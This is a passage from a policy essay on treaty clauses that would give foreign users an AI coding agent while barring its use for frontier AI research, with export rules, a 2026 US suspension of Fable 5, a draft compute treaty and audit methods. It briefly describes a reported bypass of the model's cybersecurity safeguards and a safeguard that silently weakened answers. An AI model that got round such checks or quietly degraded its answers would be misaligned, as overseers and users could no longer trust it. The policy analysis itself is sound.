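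A promise of "access" means little without a standard, because a slow service with a tiny daily quota would satisfy it. The parties could promise the recipient's users the same model, speed, volume and price as the provider's domestic customers, which would automatically cover new releases. They could also set a minimum, such as a named model that must remain available. Events in June 2026 showed that a recipient needs both.

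### Export rules on use and user

US export rules already deal with products that have both harmless and restricted uses. One such rule, *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It requires an exporter to get a license if the exporter has "knowledge" that a covered item is going to a listed destination, end use or type of end user. The end use is the job the item will do, such as running a supercomputer, and the end user is whoever will use the item. Other sections of the regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, cover military users and organizations named on the Entity List.

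Under these rules, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so an exporter cannot escape them by ignoring obvious signs. But a chip seller makes this judgment once per shipment, while the provider of a coding agent would have to make it throughout a project and would learn more as the project went on. A rule based on knowledge also gives a provider a reason to keep few records. An agreement could remove that incentive by listing facts that the provider must check, such as who owns the customer and the number of chips in a launch script, and by holding the provider responsible for whatever those checks would have revealed.

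Rules based on location also have to cover places that goods could be rerouted through. After restricting chip sales to China in October 2022, the United States extended the same controls to Macau because of the risk of diversion, according to the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Rerouting requests to a coding agent is much easier than rerouting chips, as Moonshot showed with its accounts in Singapore and Japan.

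### The order of June 12, 2026

Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

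Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. It had no clean technical way to separate users by nationality in real time, according to Business Report's *US tightens control over frontier AI models due to security concerns*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

The government was worried about a particular use of Fable because it believed someone had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, which ordinary programmers also routinely do. Nationality was a poor proxy for the danger, since the order itself barred a French hospital from using Fable to repair its booking system but did not bar an American attacker from using it.

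On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The department dropped the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return the next day. Ordinary programmers had lost Fable for 19 days over a problem unrelated to AI research.

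A floor would have helped a recipient because Anthropic's other models stayed available, but a promise of equal treatment would not have, since Anthropic cut off its American customers too. The agreement should also limit how broadly and for how long a government can suspend access. It may be impossible to confine a suspension to the dangerous use when the classifier that separates the uses has failed. A government could then reasonably suspend the whole model while the provider repairs the classifier, as long as the suspension ends after a fixed period and the government explains it. Anthropic complained that the June letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

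Such orders also have a downside for the country that issues them. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that US limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. A recipient that had once lost access would have good reason to keep a second supplier.

The recipient would also need to see the rules governing its access. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the US administration reportedly finalized a framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it. A foreign government therefore could not tell whether a promise of access was consistent with that framework.

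### How a draft treaty defines restricted research

Some proposed treaties, such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would limit computing power instead of classifying code. But a fixed cap becomes weaker as training methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after four years a developer could do with one unit of computation what used to take 81. The draft agreement therefore restricts research as well as training.

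They wrote the draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities before it can be made safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would restrict four kinds of research:

- improvements to training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI toward superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed to build it
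- methods for training superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on computation
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. A technical body would divide restricted research into work that countries must monitor and work that they must prohibit.

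This definition combines activity with effect, and it handles the easier cases well. It would allow the billing page, the travel site's reranker, the protein model and the bank's test harness. The cluster scheduler is harder to classify, because a better scheduler does not necessarily improve a training method. Repairing a crashed training job does not necessarily improve one either, although frontier developers spend much of their time on such work.

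The draft deals with that work by limiting training. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to disclose its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. An access agreement that copied the research definition without these limits would let frontier developers use coding agents for most of their engineering.

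Under this draft's limits, the insurance firm, whose run took 7.4 × 10²³ operations, would need approval from both governments' inspectors. If it were adapting a model that existed before the agreement, the limit would be 10²³ operations, and the run would be illegal unless the technical body made an exception. A country that signed the draft would therefore have to stop some projects that Fable's restriction is probably not meant to affect.

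Countries would also promise not to assist prohibited research anywhere, including by "providing controlled tools or chips". If a coding agent counted as such a tool, the provider's home country could be in breach whenever the agent helped with prohibited research abroad. That country would want the provider to block doubtful requests, so a recipient should insist on a right of appeal.

The head of the technical body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's Executive Council approved it. This procedure is sensible for a fast-moving field, but the council would initially consist only of the United States and China. Other countries could lose a permitted use without a vote, so an access agreement should require the recipient's consent to any restriction lasting more than 30 days.

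### Listing permitted or forbidden uses

Scher and colleagues use both kinds of list. People may do any research that the agreement does not restrict, but training runs above 10²² operations may use only techniques on an approved list. The difference matters most for new methods. Researchers can use a new method until the technical body restricts it, while people running a large training run have to wait until the body approves it.

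An approved list is reasonable for large training runs because there are few of them and their developers can wait. It would not work for coding, because programmers constantly find new uses for software and no annex could list them all in advance. Broad entries would not solve the problem, since "data processing" would cover deduplication for a language model's training set as well as for a search engine.

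A list of forbidden uses, with a shorter list of examples that are always permitted, suits coding agents better. The permitted list would protect work that a classifier might mistake for frontier development, such as protein models and rerankers. The agreement would have to specify which list prevails when a project fits both, as a frontier developer's test harness might. The permitted list should prevail, since blocking test harnesses would mostly inconvenience organizations like the bank.

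### How a recipient could check its coding help

A recipient could collect programming tasks from faults that its own engineers have already fixed, and regularly run them through ordinary accounts. An independent examiner would run the same tasks through an account in the provider's country. Suppose the domestic account solves about 80 percent of them. If each side attempts 400 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about

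1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 400) ≈ 5.5 percentage points.

With 2,000 tasks on each side, the margin of error falls to about 2.5 points. A few hundred tasks would therefore reveal a large loss of quality, but a small one could go unnoticed. Comparing the results task by task would usually narrow the margin, because both sides face the same mix of easy and hard problems.

The tasks should come from private code and arrive among normal requests, so that the provider cannot recognize the test and give it better service. The recipient should score permitted machine learning work separately, because a provider could badly degrade that work without much effect on an average score based mostly on web pages and payroll software.

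The provider should also log every restricted request, with the time, the reason, the classifier version and the model that answered, and give the recipient a copy. The recipient can find out what its own users were doing, so it can identify wrong blocks that the provider would miss. But a log contains only what the provider chose to record. The hidden safeguard that Anthropic first put on Fable could have weakened answers without leaving an entry in the log.

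To rule out hidden restrictions, the examiner would have to see the system that handles the recipient's requests. Some AI companies already let evaluators in, which sets a precedent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic, which he heads, has begun working with embedded evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees. An examiner with that access could compare the settings for the recipient's traffic with those for domestic traffic. The two governments should choose and pay the examiner jointly, since each would distrust an examiner the other had chosen.

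### How the other side could check for research use

The country providing access would want evidence that the restriction works. The examiner could open accounts in the recipient country and submit real frontier development work, some of it disguised. If the provider stopped 180 of 200 test projects, its recall would be 90 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The test would measure the classifier but would not show whether anyone in the country was doing restricted research by other means.

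Scher and colleagues rely largely on people for that. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organizations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. The draft's commentary puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, with probably only hundreds critical to frontier development. Inspectors could follow a group of that size, but tracking people may become less useful as AI systems take over more of the work.

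Inspectors could also look for the results of research. Under the draft, they would check whether large training runs used any technique not on the approved list. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done restricted research, even if nobody had seen the coding sessions that produced it. The check would miss a method that its inventors had not yet used in a declared run.

Few companies would welcome foreign auditors, who might learn trade secrets while looking for violations. An agreement about coding help could begin with test projects and records of chip rentals. It could require audits only of organizations that want an exemption for listed work, since they would have to explain their projects anyway.

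### The same line inside a laboratory

Amodei proposed in November 2026 that the United States limit how AI companies use their own new models. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as wanting "a principled way to draw a line" between routine AI assistance and models that build their successors without human involvement.

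The agreement would still have to define research use even with the waiting period. During that period, Anthropic's engineers could presumably use a new model to repair a billing page but not to design a training experiment. It is less clear whether they could use it to repair a crashed training job, which would not improve any method but would help finish the next model sooner. This question would come up constantly, since Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025.

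A laboratory has advantages over an outside provider. It knows which team each engineer belongs to and which code goes into its next model, so it could block the new model from whole repositories and clusters. Mistakes would also do less harm, because engineers wrongly barred from using the new model for a harmless task could use an older one for a few weeks. The laboratory could therefore draw the line broadly. But it would benefit from classifying research as product or security work, and evaluators would have to check for that.

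The length of the wait matters. Suppose the time horizon of the best models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported. After a 90-day wait, the newest model a laboratory could use for research would have a horizon a little over 40 percent shorter than its best model's. After a 14-day wait, it would be about 8 percent shorter.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, predicts that keeping to it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, under the generous assumption that the wait started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. Both figures are median estimates with wide uncertainty. Amodei's proposal covers only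 models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

Two governments could put the same wait into an access agreement. Recipients could use a new model for ordinary coding immediately, but neither they nor the company that built it could use it for frontier research until the wait ended. This would partly answer Howard's complaint that Anthropic restricts others but not itself. The company would still have an advantage if the agreement reserved frontier research for it after the wait, so a recipient might ask for its own restriction to end on the same day as the company's.

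### Models that recipients can run themselves

A recipient can run an open model on its own chips without a provider watching, so a restriction on a coding agent can withhold only the agent's advantage over the best open model. If an open model matched Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's training-speedup test, refusing flagged requests would withhold no more than sending them to Opus 4.8 would. If it matched Mythos 5, the restriction would have no effect on that task and would only inconvenience people whose work the classifier flagged by mistake.

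Scher and colleagues accept that countries could not stop people from using models already released. They would instead limit further training of those models, which takes many chips. Their draft agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100-class chips unmonitored. Such a cluster has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1,000, so a small team could run a very large coding agent without any inspector knowing.

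The team would still need chips for its experiments. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. So limits on computing can slow research even when nobody can see the coding, but they would do little to stop a team that tests ideas on small models or uses its agent to design algorithms.

Scher and colleagues also warned that checking what a finished model is doing is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025, they thought this mattered less because it wasn't clear that existing models could advance research much. METR's October assessment of Anthropic has made that judgment out of date. An agreement written today would have to cover the use of finished models as well as the training of new ones.

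### A sample clause and two disputes

The following clause uses three annexes. Annex A names the minimum model. Annex B lists distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, chip-level routines for AI, and training environments for coding agents. Annex C gives examples of permitted work, including rerankers, protein models and test harnesses.

> 1. The Provider State shall ensure that users in the Recipient State can use the Agent for software work on the same terms as its own users, and that the model in Annex A remains available to them at all times.
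> 2. Users in the Recipient State shall not use the Agent for work in Annex B unless they show that the work is not for a general-purpose language model at or near the frontier. They may use it for all other software work, and Annex C prevails over Annex B.
> 3. The provider shall notify the user whenever it restricts a request. It shall not weaken answers in any other way or restrict users by nationality.
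> 4. A user may appeal to the Examiner, who shall rule on the whole project within ten working days.
> 5. The Provider State may suspend a project that it reasonably suspects of breaching paragraph 2. It may suspend the Agent more widely for up to 14 days if it gives the Examiner its reasons.
> 6. Either State may add an item to Annex B for 30 days. A longer addition requires both States' consent, and every item expires after one year unless both renew it.

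Suppose the recipient's culture ministry is training a model of the national language from scratch, using 2,000 chips for 60 days. The provider sends the ministry's distributed training requests to a weaker model, and the ministry appeals. Because Annex B covers this work, the ministry has to show that its model is not near the frontier. With chips as fast as the insurance firm's, the run will take about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

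The ministry points out that this is about 4 percent of California's threshold for a frontier model. The Provider State replies that it is four times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. The clause does not define "near the frontier", so it does not settle the disagreement.

The parties could add a presumption that a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations is not near the frontier, unless the Examiner finds that a frontier developer will receive the model or the methods behind it. They would review this threshold each year with the rest of Annex B. Under this presumption, the ministry would win its appeal and get the full Agent for this project, up to the amount of computing it had declared.

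In another dispute, the Provider State discovers that a software company in the Recipient State has been using forty accounts to build graded programming tasks for a frontier developer in a third country. It suspends the Agent throughout the Recipient State and gives the Examiner its reasons. After 14 days it has to restore access for everyone else, but it can keep the company's project suspended. The company appeals, arguing that it writes ordinary software tests. Its sales contract shows that the buyer will use the tasks to train a frontier coding agent, so the Examiner rejects the appeal.

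The company then downloads an open model and finishes the job. It has not breached the clause, because paragraph 2 covers only the Agent. To close this gap, the Recipient State would have to outlaw such work with any tool and let inspectors check compliance. That is far more than most governments would offer in return for coding help, and a recipient would have little reason to agree unless the Provider State put comparable limits on its own laboratories.
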